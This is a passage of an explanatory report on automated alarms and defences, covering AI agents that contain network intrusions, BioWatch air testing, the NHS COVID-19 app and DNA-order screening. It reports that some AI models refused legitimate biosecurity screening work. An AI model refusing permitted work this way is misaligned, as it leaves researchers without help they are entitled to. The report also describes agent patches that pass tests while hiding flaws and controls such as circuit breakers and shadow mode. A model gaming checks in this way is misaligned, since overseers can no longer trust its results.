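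An intruder who has reached a second machine has not yet taken over the network, though. Thesis9 reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run against Zero Energy took five hours and 18 minutes. A security team that noticed the intrusion in the first hour could have approved many actions before the run ended. A slow approval may let the intruder into a few more machines without giving it the whole network, and how many depends on what it can reach from the first one. Ransomware, which encrypts files to extort money, allows less delay because it can damage each machine as soon as it gets there.

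As a compromise, an agent could isolate a laptop within seconds and immediately call an analyst to confirm or lift the isolation. The head of the Information Security Forum, an association of large companies, recommends something similar in SecurityWeek's *Why We Can't Let AI Take the Wheel of Cyber Defense*. He accepts automatic containment in the first seconds of an attack but wants people to take over when the agent's confidence falls or the stakes rise. The confidence trigger will miss cases in which the agent is confident but wrong, as the crew of USS Gettysburg was about the Super Hornets. A trigger based on the stakes is more robust because the company can list its essential machines in advance.

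### Wrongful containment at a firm with a million events

Suppose a firm logs a million events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and 20 of them belong to attacks. Its detector flags 19 of the 20, along with one in 10,000 harmless events, or about 100 a day. An AI agent reviews these 119 flags, confirming 18 of the 19 real ones and wrongly confirming 5% of the harmless ones, or five. If each event involves a different machine or account, the firm contains 23 machines or accounts a day, five of them wrongly.

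The result depends heavily on how often the agent is wrong about harmless events that the detector has already flagged:

| Harmless flags the agent wrongly confirms | Wrongful containments a day | Wrongful containments a year | Share of all containments that are wrongful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 365 | 5% |
| 5% | 5 | 1,825 | 22% |
| 20% | 20 | 7,300 | 53% |
| 50% | 50 | 18,250 | 74% |

An accuracy figure measured on ordinary traffic will probably place the agent too high in this table. Of the harmless events, the agent sees only those the detector mistook for attacks, and these are likely to be harder to classify than most. If the agent relies on the same clues as the detector, it will repeat many of the same mistakes.

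Five wrongful lockouts a day would be a nuisance for a firm with thousands of employees, but if one in a hundred hit an essential server, the firm would wrongly shut off an essential server about 18 times a year. ISACA describes a hypothetical server that handles $10 million in transactions an hour and has no backup. Isolating it might be the right technical response to an intruder and still do more harm than the intrusion. In another ISACA example, an agent mistakes an end-of-quarter financial backup for data theft and revokes an administrator's access.

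Ordinary antivirus software has made this kind of mistake on a large scale. In April 2010, an update to McAfee's product misidentified a core Windows XP file as a virus and quarantined it, and many of the affected computers restarted repeatedly. Unlike CrowdStrike's file in 2024, the update ran as its code specified, and the damage came from quarantining the mislabeled file.

The error rate a system can be allowed depends on the consequences of its errors. An agent that suspends accounts would be useless if it were right only half the time, but in DARPA's contest, a team whose submissions were only half right lost just 6% of its score on a challenge. The organisers wanted to encourage experiments, and a wrong bug report mostly wastes a developer's time. Even so, accuracy penalties dropped the company Theori from second place to third, which cost it $1.5 million in prize money.

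A firm can measure the rate of wrongful containments on its own network before it gives an agent any power to act. ISACA recommends "shadow mode", in which the agent proposes actions, analysts make the decisions, and the firm records how often they differ. To count wrongful containments, the firm in the example would have to examine only 23 proposals a day, and after a month it would have nearly 700, enough for a fairly precise estimate. The trial should run for at least a quarter, however, because a month might not include an end-of-quarter backup. It would also provide much less information about missed attacks, because nobody examines the million events that the system let through.

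A trial also can't fully predict how often a defence will make errors when someone is trying to cause them. An airliner's crew has no reason to imitate a missile, but an attacker may want a network's defence to overreact, because locking out staff or shutting down a service can serve the attacker's purpose without any further break-in. The error rate then depends partly on what the attacker does, so the firm needs to limit how much harm its own defence can do.

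ISACA suggests a circuit breaker, a control outside the agent that halts it after a set number of actions in a given time. If the example firm set a limit of five containments in ten minutes, its usual 23 a day would very rarely reach that limit by chance. A tripped breaker would almost always mean that many machines were under attack or that the agent was repeating a mistake. In a real ransomware outbreak, the breaker would stop containment when the firm most needed it. A firm could reduce this harm by setting a higher limit for laptops than for servers and keeping someone on duty who can quickly reset the breaker.

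### When people or other agents do the checking

Checking an AI agent's patches can cost much more than producing them. Zhang and colleagues had two agents try to patch all 63 planted flaws, three times each. The model use cost about $341 in total, while checking the patches by hand took two person-weeks. A firm that buys such an agent to save money will be tempted to skip the checking or give reviewers too little time for it.

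The example firm's analysts would have the same problem. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 119 flags would take about 20 hours a day, while reviewing only the 23 that the agent confirmed would take about four. But almost four out of five of those confirmations are right, and controlled experiments on automation bias in other kinds of work suggest that people will approve some of the wrong ones too. If analysts caught three of the five mistakes each day, the firm would still make two wrongful containments a day, both recorded as approved by a person.

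A security manager could test how carefully analysts check an automated system's verdicts by slipping known false ones into their queue and counting how many they approve. This would measure automation bias in that team, with its own workload and tools, better than a general survey of whether analysts trust AI. DARPA's organisers used a similar test on the competing systems, sending them 13 bug reports, five of them deliberately false, to see which they would reject.

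Some of DARPA's contestants avoided relying on judgement by having their systems confirm a bug report only if it matched an input that had crashed the program. Alerts about intruders can rarely be tested so conclusively, because an employee and a thief using the employee's password can do the same things. An analyst can sometimes check by phoning the employee, which is slow but does not depend on the data that may have misled the agent.

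Having agents check one another is faster, but a second agent adds little safety if it relies on the same misleading data or treats the first agent's verdict as already checked. The captain of USS Sides made a similar mistake in 1988, when he assumed that the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes understood the situation better than he did because their ship had better radar.

Cyber Shield would rely on "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that defend against them. Its designers could assign one agent to check each containment action, and they would need to test the agents together as well as individually.

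Even one agent may produce different verdicts on the same event, because language models usually generate text partly at random. A small change in how the event is described can also change the verdict.

Inconsistency matters more in security than in most work because an attacker can try again. Suppose an agent has an independent 3% chance of missing each version of an attack. An attacker who sends 20 versions has about a 46% chance of getting at least one through. Harmless activity also repeats, so an agent that clears a nightly backup 99% of the time will still interrupt it three or four times a year. A firm should therefore test an agent on many repetitions and small variations of the same event, and should not be much reassured by a single accuracy score.

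### Patches that pass their tests

Zhang and colleagues manually reviewed patches that had already passed automated checks. Each patched program still built, the input that had crashed it no longer did, and the functional tests passed. Some of the patches were still wrong. A test suite covers only what its developers thought to test, so it can miss a patch that stops a crash by removing the feature that crashed.

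An image program might crash when a picture contains an oversized colour profile. A careful patch would reject profiles above a safe size, while a careless one would prevent the crash by ignoring all colour profiles. Both patches pass if no test includes a picture with a profile. A hospital that installs the careless patch might then see its scans in the wrong shades. CrowdStrike's validator had the same weakness in 2024, since it approved a file using an incorrect definition.

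Some contestants' systems also used a language model to judge whether a patch fixed the cause of a flaw or only hid it, and two ran another round of fuzzing on the patched program. More fuzzing can reveal remaining crashes, but it won't reveal that a feature is missing if the program doesn't crash. Three systems sometimes wrote patches without any input that triggered the flaw, so they could not confirm that the repair worked. Their designers limited the number of these patches and held most of them back until later in the contest.

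For this reason, it matters that a project's maintainers, the people who look after its code, make the final decision. They know which features users rely on. After the contest, DARPA offered the finalists $1.4 million more to use their systems on important software, and it tracked how they worked with maintainers. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Maintainers' time will become the bottleneck if agents keep finding flaws faster than people can review repairs. The NCSC has warned of a "patch wave" that most organisations won't be able to keep up with. Staged release would then matter more, because users would install more patches that nobody had examined closely.

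### One model at many firms

Defensive agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake at many firms at once. Suppose the maker of a popular accounting program releases an update that encrypts old records to protect them. An agent could mistake this for ransomware. Within minutes, agents might isolate the accounting computers at every firm that uses the program and the same model, even without a faulty security update.

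A local trial would not fully solve this, because the agent may have worked perfectly for months before the accounting program changed. A circuit breaker would limit how many machines each firm lost, but all the firms would still need people to sort out the problem at the same time. The model's maker could help by watching for a sudden rise in containments across its customers, which no single firm can see, and pausing that type of action everywhere.

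Requiring a second model to agree before an essential machine goes offline would also help, if the two models make different mistakes. Models trained on similar material may make some of the same ones, much as the Patriot radars in Iraq shared a source of false tracks. The winning system in DARPA's contest combined eight patching agents of different designs so that one could succeed where others failed. Its win gives some support for using varied designs, although Zhang and colleagues attribute much of its lead to its continuing to run when its rivals stopped.

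Shared models can also become unavailable at the same time. The Cloudflare outage of November 2025 affected both OpenAI and Anthropic. A firm whose defence depends on a model in another company's data centre needs a simpler backup that works without the model. The firm also has to decide beforehand whether the backup will allow or block unchecked activity.

### What a defender can undo

Network defenders have advantages that air-defence crews lack. An administrator can restore a suspended account in seconds, but nobody can undo a missile strike on an airliner. Defenders can log every step an agent takes and replay its decision later, whereas the Patriot battalion's data recorders were not working when its missiles killed Nathan White. Defenders can also test an agent on a copy of their systems. AISI had a range of models search a staging version of its own research platform for errors for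 two weeks. The models found several, including one that let an attacker impersonate other users, and the search never put the live platform at risk.

Reversibility lowers the evidence a defender needs before acting. The loss from acting on a false alarm, C in the threshold rule, can be split up as

C = h × t + R

where h is the harm for each hour the action lasts, t is the number of hours until someone reverses it, and R is the harm that remains afterwards. Suppose that isolating a laptop costs $50 an hour, someone restores it after an hour, and no harm remains. If letting a real intruder continue would cost $50,000, isolating the laptop is worthwhile at any probability above about 0.1%. If nobody notices until Monday, 60 hours later, C rises to $3,000 and the threshold to about 6%. A reversible action is cheap only if someone is available to reverse it.

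The person also needs access. During its outages, Cloudflare found that its own security controls kept staff from reaching the tools they needed. An agent that suspends administrators' accounts could also lock them out. A firm should keep a few emergency accounts that the agent cannot suspend or change, guard them closely, and practice using them.

For some actions R is large however quickly someone responds:

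| Action | How to reverse it | Harm that may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend an office account | Restore access | Little, if someone responds promptly |
| Install a patch | Return to the old version | Data that the faulty version lost or altered |
| Delete a suspect file | Restore a backup | Work done since the last backup |
| Isolate a hospital's patient-monitoring system | Reconnect it | An emergency that staff missed while it was offline |
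| Shut down industrial equipment | Restart it, sometimes over days | Damage to the equipment, or injuries from an unsafe stop |

Hospitals and factories need different rules for automated defense than offices do, even when they run the same software. A disconnected records server may be easy to reconnect, but that doesn't undo the harm to a patient who received the wrong drug while it was offline. Some industrial processes have a safe stopping point, while others become dangerous if one part stops and the rest keeps going. An agent watching network traffic may not be able to tell them apart.

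The NCSC advises defenders to consider an automated action's reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Defenders shouldn't simply average these factors, because a predictable action that affects only one machine can still be unacceptable if that machine is keeping someone alive. Guidance from the NCSC and international partners recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks at first, according to an NCSC article carried by New Business. An agent is "not ready for deployment" if an organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain what it does, as quoted by Greenberg in *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*.

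Critical equipment can still have some automatic protection. An agent could block new connections from outside without cutting the links between a patient monitor and the nurses' station, or stop remote changes to a factory's controls while operators on site keep running them. Engineers and clinicians would have to work out beforehand which connections can be cut safely, and test the effects of cutting them while the equipment is out of service. If an intruder had already reached the equipment, the agent would alert the people beside it and let them decide whether to shut it down.

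## Automated alarms for disease: BioWatch and the NHS COVID-19 app

BioWatch, an American programme that began in 2003, tests city air for germs that an attacker might release. Officials discuss each positive result before anyone acts on it. By the end of 2014 the programme had produced 149 positive results, and investigators had linked none of them to an attack. The NHS COVID-19 app, launched in England and Wales in September 2020, sent alerts straight to people's phones with instructions to isolate at home. It sent about seven million alerts in its first year. Most of the people who received one had probably not caught the virus, but the alerts probably prevented thousands of deaths.

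### From the filter to the laboratory

In 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five Americans. The government set up BioWatch in a hurry, and the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had air collectors running in 20 metropolitan areas within 80 days of the president's announcement. GAO's *DHS Should Not Pursue BioWatch Upgrades or Enhancements* (2015) describes a network that had grown to about 600 collectors, mostly outdoors, in more than 30 areas.

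Each BioWatch collector draws air through a filter for up to 24 hours. Delivering the filter to a public health laboratory can take four hours, and testing it can take another eight. A result arrives between 12 and 36 hours after the filter traps a germ.

The laboratory uses the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies chosen stretches of DNA until there is enough to detect. Staff first run one test for each germ on the list. If a test is positive, they run several more for other stretches of the same germ's DNA. If those are positive too, the laboratory declares a "BioWatch Actionable Result".

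Repeating the test protects against laboratory errors, but less so against harmless relatives of the germ, which may share several of the same stretches of DNA. All 149 results came from tests for two bacteria, *Brucella* and *Francisella tularensis*, which causes tularaemia. Most were for *Francisella*, and GAO reports that scientists attributed these to a relative that lives naturally in the environment and does not cause disease. Before BioWatch, scientists had no reason to find out how common such relatives were in city air.

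### 149 positives and no attack

If 600 collectors had each supplied one filter a day from 2003 to 2014, the laboratories would have tested about 2.6 million filters. The 149 positives would then be about one in every 18,000 filters, but every positive that investigators traced was harmless.

BioWatch produced an average of about 12 harmless positives a year. Suppose a real attack happened once every 50 years and BioWatch always detected it. There would be about 620 harmless positives for each real one, so any given positive would have about a 0.16% chance of being real. By the threshold rule, an official should act on a positive only if missing an attack would do more than 620 times as much harm as acting on a false alarm. An attack on a city could easily do 620 times as much harm as a wasted conference call, but it is much less clear that it would do 620 times as much harm as a needless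 evacuation of the city.

People disagree about whether the 149 results were false alarms. Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, called them false positives, and WUSF (2015), a public radio station, reported "dozens of false alarms". But an actionable result is defined only as the laboratory finding matching genetic material, which GAO notes does not necessarily signal an attack. By that definition, a test that detects a dangerous bacterium living naturally in the soil has worked correctly.

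The narrower definition is useful to someone checking the laboratory's work, but a health officer deciding whether to hand out antibiotics needs to know whether anyone is in danger. Most of the 149 are hard to defend even under that definition, because the tests were supposed to identify the species that causes tularaemia and had found a different one.

### A stricter cutoff and a better test

In August 2011, as one of several changes to the tests, DHS lowered the number of copying cycles a laboratory could run before it had to call a sample negative. Each cycle roughly doubles the DNA, so with three fewer cycles, for example, a sample would have to start with about eight times as much DNA to count as positive. The stricter cutoff prevents some false alarms but makes a thin cloud of a real germ easier to miss.

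In December 2012, laboratories began using new tests designed to tell the dangerous species of *Francisella* from the harmless ones. Unlike the stricter cutoff, these tests can reduce false alarms without making a dangerous germ easier to miss. DHS had also stopped testing for *Brucella* in 2008, after CDC decided it was a lesser threat.

BioWatch produced no actionable results from the adoption of the new *Francisella* tests to the end of 2014. GAO was cautious about crediting the changes, because the annual number had varied widely before then for unexplained reasons. The improvement also may not last. Bacteria evolve, and the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, warned that laboratories would have to keep adjusting the tests as new relatives of the target bacterium appeared.

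### The conference

Each BioWatch area has an advisory committee of public health officials, emergency services and others. After an actionable result, the committee works with federal officials to decide whether the public is in danger and how to respond.

If positive results had automatically triggered an evacuation or the mass distribution of antibiotics, American cities could have had up to 149 such responses without a single attack. Mass medication causes side effects and evacuations cause accidents, so a few conference calls prevented what could have been substantial harm.

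The calls use up some of the little time left after laboratory testing. DHS's *BioWatch Limited Competition 2026*, a funding notice, cites an analysis finding that many people exposed in an anthrax attack would become critically ill within two days. If the result takes the full 36 hours, officials have 12 hours left to confer, decide and get medicine to people.

The officials also have little chance to practise. The officers who confirmed missile warnings in 1979 and 1980 held about seven conferences a day, whereas 12 results a year across 30 areas works out to one every two or three years for each. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Biological Threat Detection and Response Challenges Remain for BioWatch* (2021) lists what went wrong in full-scale exercises between 2015 and 2018. Some key people did not know about, or were left out of, the meetings that followed a positive result. Some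 laboratories had no backup staff, and some local officials were hesitant to warn the public. The committees needed exercises more after 2012 because they had fewer real results to discuss, but in 2018 the programme's new managers stopped running full-scale exercises routinely and left them to local areas. DHS later agreed to bring them back.

There is less direct evidence about trust. Defense Daily reported that an official told Congress the new tests would spare laboratories and committees the extra analysis and discussion that harmless bacteria caused. This suggests that the false alarms had become a burden. The officials' hesitation in the exercises could equally have come from doubts about the results or from lack of practice.

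### What BioWatch would miss

Nobody knows how likely BioWatch is to detect a real attack. DHS officials told GAO that it could detect one large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but they had not worked out how well the equipment had to perform to detect an attack of that size. They could not release live anthrax in a city, so they relied on tests in sealed chambers, harmless substitutes and computer models. They had never combined the test results with the models to check the claim.

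The inspector general found that BioWatch covered 22 of the 50 states and tested for only six of the 14 germs on a 2017 list of threats. In 34 of its 35 areas, collectors had sometimes failed to take samples. Loss of power, including from unplugged collectors, caused 906 of these failures, and vandalism, tampering or theft caused 13.

The unplugged collectors are the least serious problem. Over the roughly 21 months counted, 600 collectors should have produced nearly 390,000 samples, so about one in 400 was missing. An attack using one of the other eight germs would go undetected even if every collector worked perfectly.

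### Two attempts to go faster

DHS twice tried to replace the daily filter with a faster system. The first attempt, Generation-3, was a "laboratory in a box" that would sample the air, run the tests and report the result every four to six hours without human involvement. DHS tested two candidate devices in 2010 and 2011, but only one remained after the other failed to meet requirements. Defense Daily reported that members of Congress and a DHS official put the system's lifetime cost at $5.7 billion. DHS cancelled the project in April 2014 because it judged that the advantages did not justify the cost.

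Faster testing would also have meant four to six tests a day instead of one. At the same error rate per test, harmless positives would have risen from 12 a year to somewhere between 50 and 75. GAO added that the number of lives an earlier warning would save depended on how quickly officials responded, which a faster detector could not change.

The second attempt, Biological Detection for the 21st Century, combined continuous air sensors with machine-learning software meant to learn what was normal for a place and flag anything unusual. According to GAO's *DHS Exploring New Methods to Replace BioWatch* (2021), pollen, soil and diesel exhaust can produce signals similar to those of a dangerous germ. DHS hoped the software would filter these out, but nobody had used such software to detect germs in a city. In one set of tests, the technology detected material simulating a dangerous virus in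 only eight of 168 attempts, HSToday reported. DHS later paused the programme to reassess it, according to Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold*.

In 2026 BioWatch still collects filters every 24 hours and tests them by PCR. The New York Times reported in November that such systems "have never been significantly updated". That is a fair description of the collectors, but the laboratory tests have changed. Mauroni (2026), in *Why Is It So Hard to Talk About Biological Preparedness?*, objects that the newspaper treats one set of air detectors as all of the country's preparations. He blames Congress for not funding improvements, and thinks nobody wanted to close a flawed programme that might one day detect a real attack.

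The administration's budget proposal for 2027 would keep funding BioWatch, according to AFCEA, an association for defence communications specialists. DHS is also running a prize contest for algorithms that could recognise unfamiliar germs from the genetic material in air and other samples. Newsroom America's *DHS S&T Names Eight Finalists* (2026) reported that DHS chose eight finalists in November.

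### How a phone estimated exposure

The NHS app warned people that they had recently been near someone with COVID-19. Phones with the app exchanged random codes over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. When users tested positive and agreed to share the result, other phones checked whether they had picked up those users' codes. If a phone had, the app gave the encounter a risk score. In simplified form, this was

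risk score = minutes of contact × weight for distance × weight for infectiousness

The phone estimated distance from the strength of the radio signal, and infectiousness from how close in time the encounter was to the other person's symptoms or positive test. If the score passed a threshold, the app told the user to isolate. This alert usually arrived within four hours of the other person reporting the result.

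The score was a rough guide to the risk of infection. A body or a bag can weaken a Bluetooth signal, making a close contact look distant. *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) points out that ventilation and protective equipment also affect that risk, but the score took no account of either.

Kendall and colleagues estimated that between October and December 2020, 5% to 7% of people who received an alert later reported a positive test. The share who had the virus was higher, because not everyone took a test or reported the result, and contacts without symptoms could not get a free PCR test until spring 2021. National surveys suggested there were 1.5 to 3 times as many infections as reported cases. Even if the true share was three times the estimate, about four in five people told to isolate did not have the virus.

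As with BioWatch, it is debatable whether these were false alarms. The alerts were meant only to tell people that they had been exposed, and often they had been. But people who stayed at home for days without being infected bore the same burden whether or not they had been exposed.

### Lowering the threshold in 2020

The app's managers first changed its threshold on 29 October 2020, lowering it to send more alerts. The number of alerts per reported case then rose 2.9-fold. Kendall and colleagues cite an earlier analysis, by some of the same researchers, which estimated that the share of infections the app prevented rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8.

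The additional alerts were therefore about 75% to 95% as useful, on average, as the earlier ones. If the earlier alerts were worth the disruption, most of the new ones probably were too, which suggests that the original threshold was too strict. Restrictions and infection rates were also changing that autumn, so this was not a controlled experiment. The managers lowered the threshold again in December.

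### The "pingdemic"

By July 2021 England was lifting its restrictions, infections were rising quickly, and more people had the app because it was a convenient way to check in at pubs and other venues. In the week of 15 to 21 July the app sent more than 600,000 alerts, according to Digital Health's *NHS Covid-19 app updated to reduce number of ‘pings’* (2021). No more than 13.9 million phones had contact tracing switched on, so at least 4% of them received an alert that week. Newspapers called the wave of alerts a "pingdemic", and City AM's *Fewer close contacts of coronavirus sufferers to be pinged* reported that hospitality was among the industries short of staff.

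Users could switch off contact tracing or delete the app. The number of phones with tracing on fell to 10.6 million by late September. Kendall and colleagues think the number of alerts and the bad press may have caused the drop. The app could no longer warn people who left or use their positive tests to warn others, so the excess alerts may also have led to missed infections.

The alerts had also become less informative. In May 2021, when the virus was rare, the odds of reporting a positive test were 77 times as high for users with a recent alert as for other users. At its lowest, the ratio was 2.4. Kendall and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the spread of the virus through the population rather than to a fault in the app. Close contact with an infected person raises someone's risk far above other people's when infections are rare, but the difference shrinks as the virus spreads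 because people without an alert are then at considerable risk too.

When someone without symptoms tested positive, the app had alerted people they had met in the previous five days. On 2 August the government cut this to two days. Its announcement, *NHS COVID-19 app updated to notify fewer contacts to isolate*, stressed that the risk threshold had not changed.

In its announcement, the government promised fewer alerts but said "the same number of high-risk contacts" would isolate. That could be true only if the contacts from three to five days earlier were all low-risk. The government's reasoning supported only a weaker claim, that people were unlikely to be at their most infectious that early. The new cutoff probably missed a few infections but spared many people from isolation, which may well have been a good tradeoff.

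A more useful change came on 16 August, when fully vaccinated contacts in England no longer had to isolate and could take a PCR test instead. This made false alarms much less harmful without requiring the app to send fewer alerts. It also put a laboratory test between the first signal and the most disruptive response, as BioWatch had done from the start.

### Lives saved and days at home

Kendall and colleagues estimate that in its first year the app prevented about one million infections, 44,000 hospital cases and 9,600 deaths. They multiplied five quantities:

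infections prevented = alerts × share infected × share of infectious period affected × reduction in risky contacts × later infections avoided

The third term is the part of a person's infectious period that fell after the alert but before they would have found out some other way. The last term is the chain of infections the person would have started.

The researchers had good data on the number of alerts but little on how people responded to them, so they assumed that an average user cut risky contacts by 60% until mid-May 2021 and by 40% after that. Varying these and other assumptions gives a range of 4,600 to 13,000 deaths prevented. The model leaves out some possible benefits, such as users staying away from crowds to avoid an alert. Christophe Fraser, a co-author, also led the scientists who advised the app's team, so the paper isn't independent, though readers can check its assumptions.

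Dividing the year's seven million alerts by the deaths prevented gives about 730 alerts per life saved, with a range of 540 to 1,500. If every alert had led to a full ten days at home, people would have isolated for about 7,300 days per life saved. The real figure was lower because many people isolated only partly or not at all. The burden was often modest for people who could work from home, but others lost pay. *Perceptions of the Agency and Responsibility of the NHS COVID-19 App*, a study of Twitter posts, mentions users who isolated because of incorrect results and suffered financially.

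Preventing the same number of infections saved only about a tenth as many lives in July as in the previous winter, a change hidden by the average over the year. The researchers estimated that 1.9% of cases ended in death during the winter's Alpha wave and 0.2% during the summer's Delta wave, by which time many people had been vaccinated. In the threshold rule, the loss from a missed infection had fallen sharply while the loss from a needless isolation had not, so the case for a stricter setting was much stronger than in winter.

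The alerts were still doing some good. In its announcement, the government credited the app with preventing more than 50,000 infections and 1,600 hospital admissions in the first three weeks of July, assuming 60% compliance. If compliance was closer to the 40% that Kendall and colleagues later used, the app would have prevented about a third fewer infections. Cases fell steeply soon after alerts peaked. Some researchers have suggested that the mass isolation contributed to the fall, but nobody has established this.

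### A committee or a cutoff

A review conference suits BioWatch because the system produces only about 12 results a year, nearly all of them harmless, and a response could disrupt a whole city. The app sent hundreds of thousands of alerts, each affecting one person. At ten minutes each, reviewing 600,000 alerts in a week would have taken about 2,500 people working full time.

A national health service could perhaps have found that many people, but they would have had little to review. The codes were anonymous, so an official could not ask where two people had met or whether a window was open. A delay would also have done more harm than it does in most BioWatch cases, because an infected person could pass on the virus while waiting for a decision. England's human contact tracers, who did interview people, reached fewer contacts per case when infections were high. Only the person who received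 an app alert could judge it individually, usually with no more information than the phone supplied.

The app's managers could correct millions of decisions at once by changing a setting. Within weeks, users' test results showed what share of the people alerted had caught the virus, so the managers could compare the app before and after a change. When BioWatch tightened its cutoff in 2011, officials could count the drop in false alarms, but they could not tell how many attacks the new cutoff would miss, because they had none to learn from.

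## AI systems that guard against biological threats

Companies that make DNA to order check each order and the customer's identity. AI laboratories limit which biology questions their models will answer. Software might also give early warning of an outbreak by spotting unfamiliar germs in sewage or patients' samples. Order checks and question limits mostly do harm by blocking or delaying legitimate researchers, some of whom work on vaccines. A false outbreak alarm could disrupt a whole city.

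| Defence | Whom it protects | Whom it can harm | Who reviews its decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Anyone an engineered germ could infect | Researchers whose orders it delays or blocks | The supplier's staff |
| Filters on AI models | The same public | Biologists whose questions it refuses | Nobody at the moment of refusal, though some laboratories vet users for wider access |
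| Early warning by sequencing | People in the path of an outbreak | People under a needless quarantine or treatment | Public health officials |

### How a supplier checks an order

Laboratories use made-to-order DNA to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and drugs. A skilled person could also use it to create a dangerous germ without having a live sample. Suppliers are well placed to prevent this because they know who is ordering what, according to the think tank IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain*.

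Most screening follows the "best match" method in American guidance from 2010, which the government updated in 2023:

1. Software examines every stretch of 200 DNA letters in the order, along with the proteins that the DNA could encode.
2. It compares each stretch with a database of known organisms and finds the closest match.
3. If that match belongs to a germ or toxin on a government control list, the software flags the order. It makes an exception if an unlisted organism has the same sequence.
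4. The supplier then checks whether the customer has a good reason to want the DNA.

NIST, the US standards agency, tried six screening programs on 999 fragments, half of them from listed germs and half from harmless organisms. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence screening* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports that each program caught at least 95% of the dangerous fragments. On average, the programs wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless ones.

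About half of the wrongly flagged fragments came from *E. coli* K-12, a harmless strain that laboratories use routinely. It shares much of its DNA with strains that make people ill, so a fragment's closest match can easily be one of those strains. BioWatch had the same problem with harmless relatives of the tularaemia bacterium.

Unlike the Patriot radars in Iraq, the programs rarely made the same mistake, and a majority vote of the six classified every fragment correctly. A second program could therefore clear many false flags cheaply. Real orders are harder to classify, however, because NIST had tried to choose unambiguous fragments. Even so, the programs sometimes applied different definitions. One cleared a piece of the tularaemia bacterium because it came from a gene for ordinary metabolism, and NIST counted this as a miss.

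Comparing DNA orders with lists of known threats has become less reliable because AI protein design software can propose variants of a toxin that look unlike anything on the lists. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, found that thousands of such variants got past existing screening tools. They then worked with others in the field to develop and distribute updated algorithms that detected more of them. Suppliers also need to know how many harmless orders an updated tool flags, because detecting more threats usually means more false alarms. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes moving towards screening sequences by their function, which could reduce both missed threats and false alarms if software can predict function well enough.

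However much DNA screening software improves, it will still flag some orders from harmless customers. A vaccine developer, for example, may need a piece of a dangerous virus. The software would be correct to identify the DNA as dangerous, so someone also has to check the customer.

### What it takes to clear a customer

*Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier estimates that checking the customer costs £73 per flagged order, while checking the DNA sequence costs 53 pence. The researchers also compared screeners using simulated orders from 41 real researchers. Each screener had to confirm the customer's employer and email address, search sanctions lists and look for related work.

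A person screening a customer alone took an average of 15.6 minutes, at a cost of $14.04. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gathered the information and a person made the decision, screening took 2.5 minutes and cost $1.18. The model and the people each got roughly one check in ten wrong. The comparison may overstate the model's advantage, because the researchers spent more effort refining its instructions than training the two human screeners. The comparison also excludes the delay when a supplier asks a customer for more documents.

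With the model's help, the person spent only about 1.2 minutes reviewing each customer. The researchers did not assess the final decisions, so nobody knows how many of the model's mistakes a reviewer would catch in that time. In a small additional test with a fictional customer, all ten setups noticed most of the warning signs, but eight accepted a false claim about the customer's employer. Acelas and colleagues want human reviewers to keep the final decision, but that protects the public only if the reviewers examine the evidence.

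Suppose suppliers receive a million orders a year and flag 2% of them, and one order every ten years comes from an attacker. Reviewers would clear about 200,000 harmless flags for each flag on an attacker's order, and most reviewers would never see an attacker. A reviewer working alone could clear about 30 customers in an eight-hour day, but at 1.2 minutes each the number rises to 400. Laird and colleagues warn that false flags tire screeners and could lead them to miss a dangerous order. Their prediction is plausible, given how Patriot crews came to trust a machine that was usually right.

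Some customers will also wait longer than others. Acelas and colleagues point out that students, new companies and researchers at institutions with little online presence are harder to verify, which could particularly affect poorer countries. Their sample consisted of people with published work or other public records, so it probably understates the problem.

The researchers had to exclude several AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because the models often refused to do the screening, citing biosecurity concerns. Refusals meant to prevent biological attacks were obstructing screening that had the same purpose.

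### Rules that make suppliers more cautious

American screening guidance was voluntary at first and later became a condition of federal research funding. An executive order overrode that condition in mid-2025, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter replacement, which takes full effect in October 2027. The security organisation NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main requirements:

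- Anyone with federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and DNA-printing machines from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must verify their customers and send every order of 50 or more DNA letters through a screening program that NIST has approved.
- Screeners must report flagged orders to authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers must report concerns they cannot resolve.
- A new DNA-printing machine must refuse any job that an approved screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

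Cutting the minimum length for screening from 200 letters of DNA to 50 will probably flag more harmless sequences, because unrelated organisms are more likely to share a short stretch. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding, and the violation can count against the whole university. The MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt welcomed the policy but expects it to create a lot of work for biosafety officers, according to the Chinese news report 王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*.

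The policy does not cover privately funded buyers. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in calling for a law that would cover them. Their letter was published as FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Britain, New Zealand and the EU have their own screening initiatives. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) thinks foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep selling in the United States.

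The EU's proposed Biotech Act would make screening compulsory. RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) draws on interviews with people who handle compliance and legal risk at screening companies. Suppliers now reject fewer than one order in 100,000. RAND Europe expects that once suppliers face legal risk for shipping the wrong order, they will flag 0.5% to 4% of orders and release 95% to 99% of those after review. It predicts that they would wrongly reject 0.01% to 0.11% of all orders.

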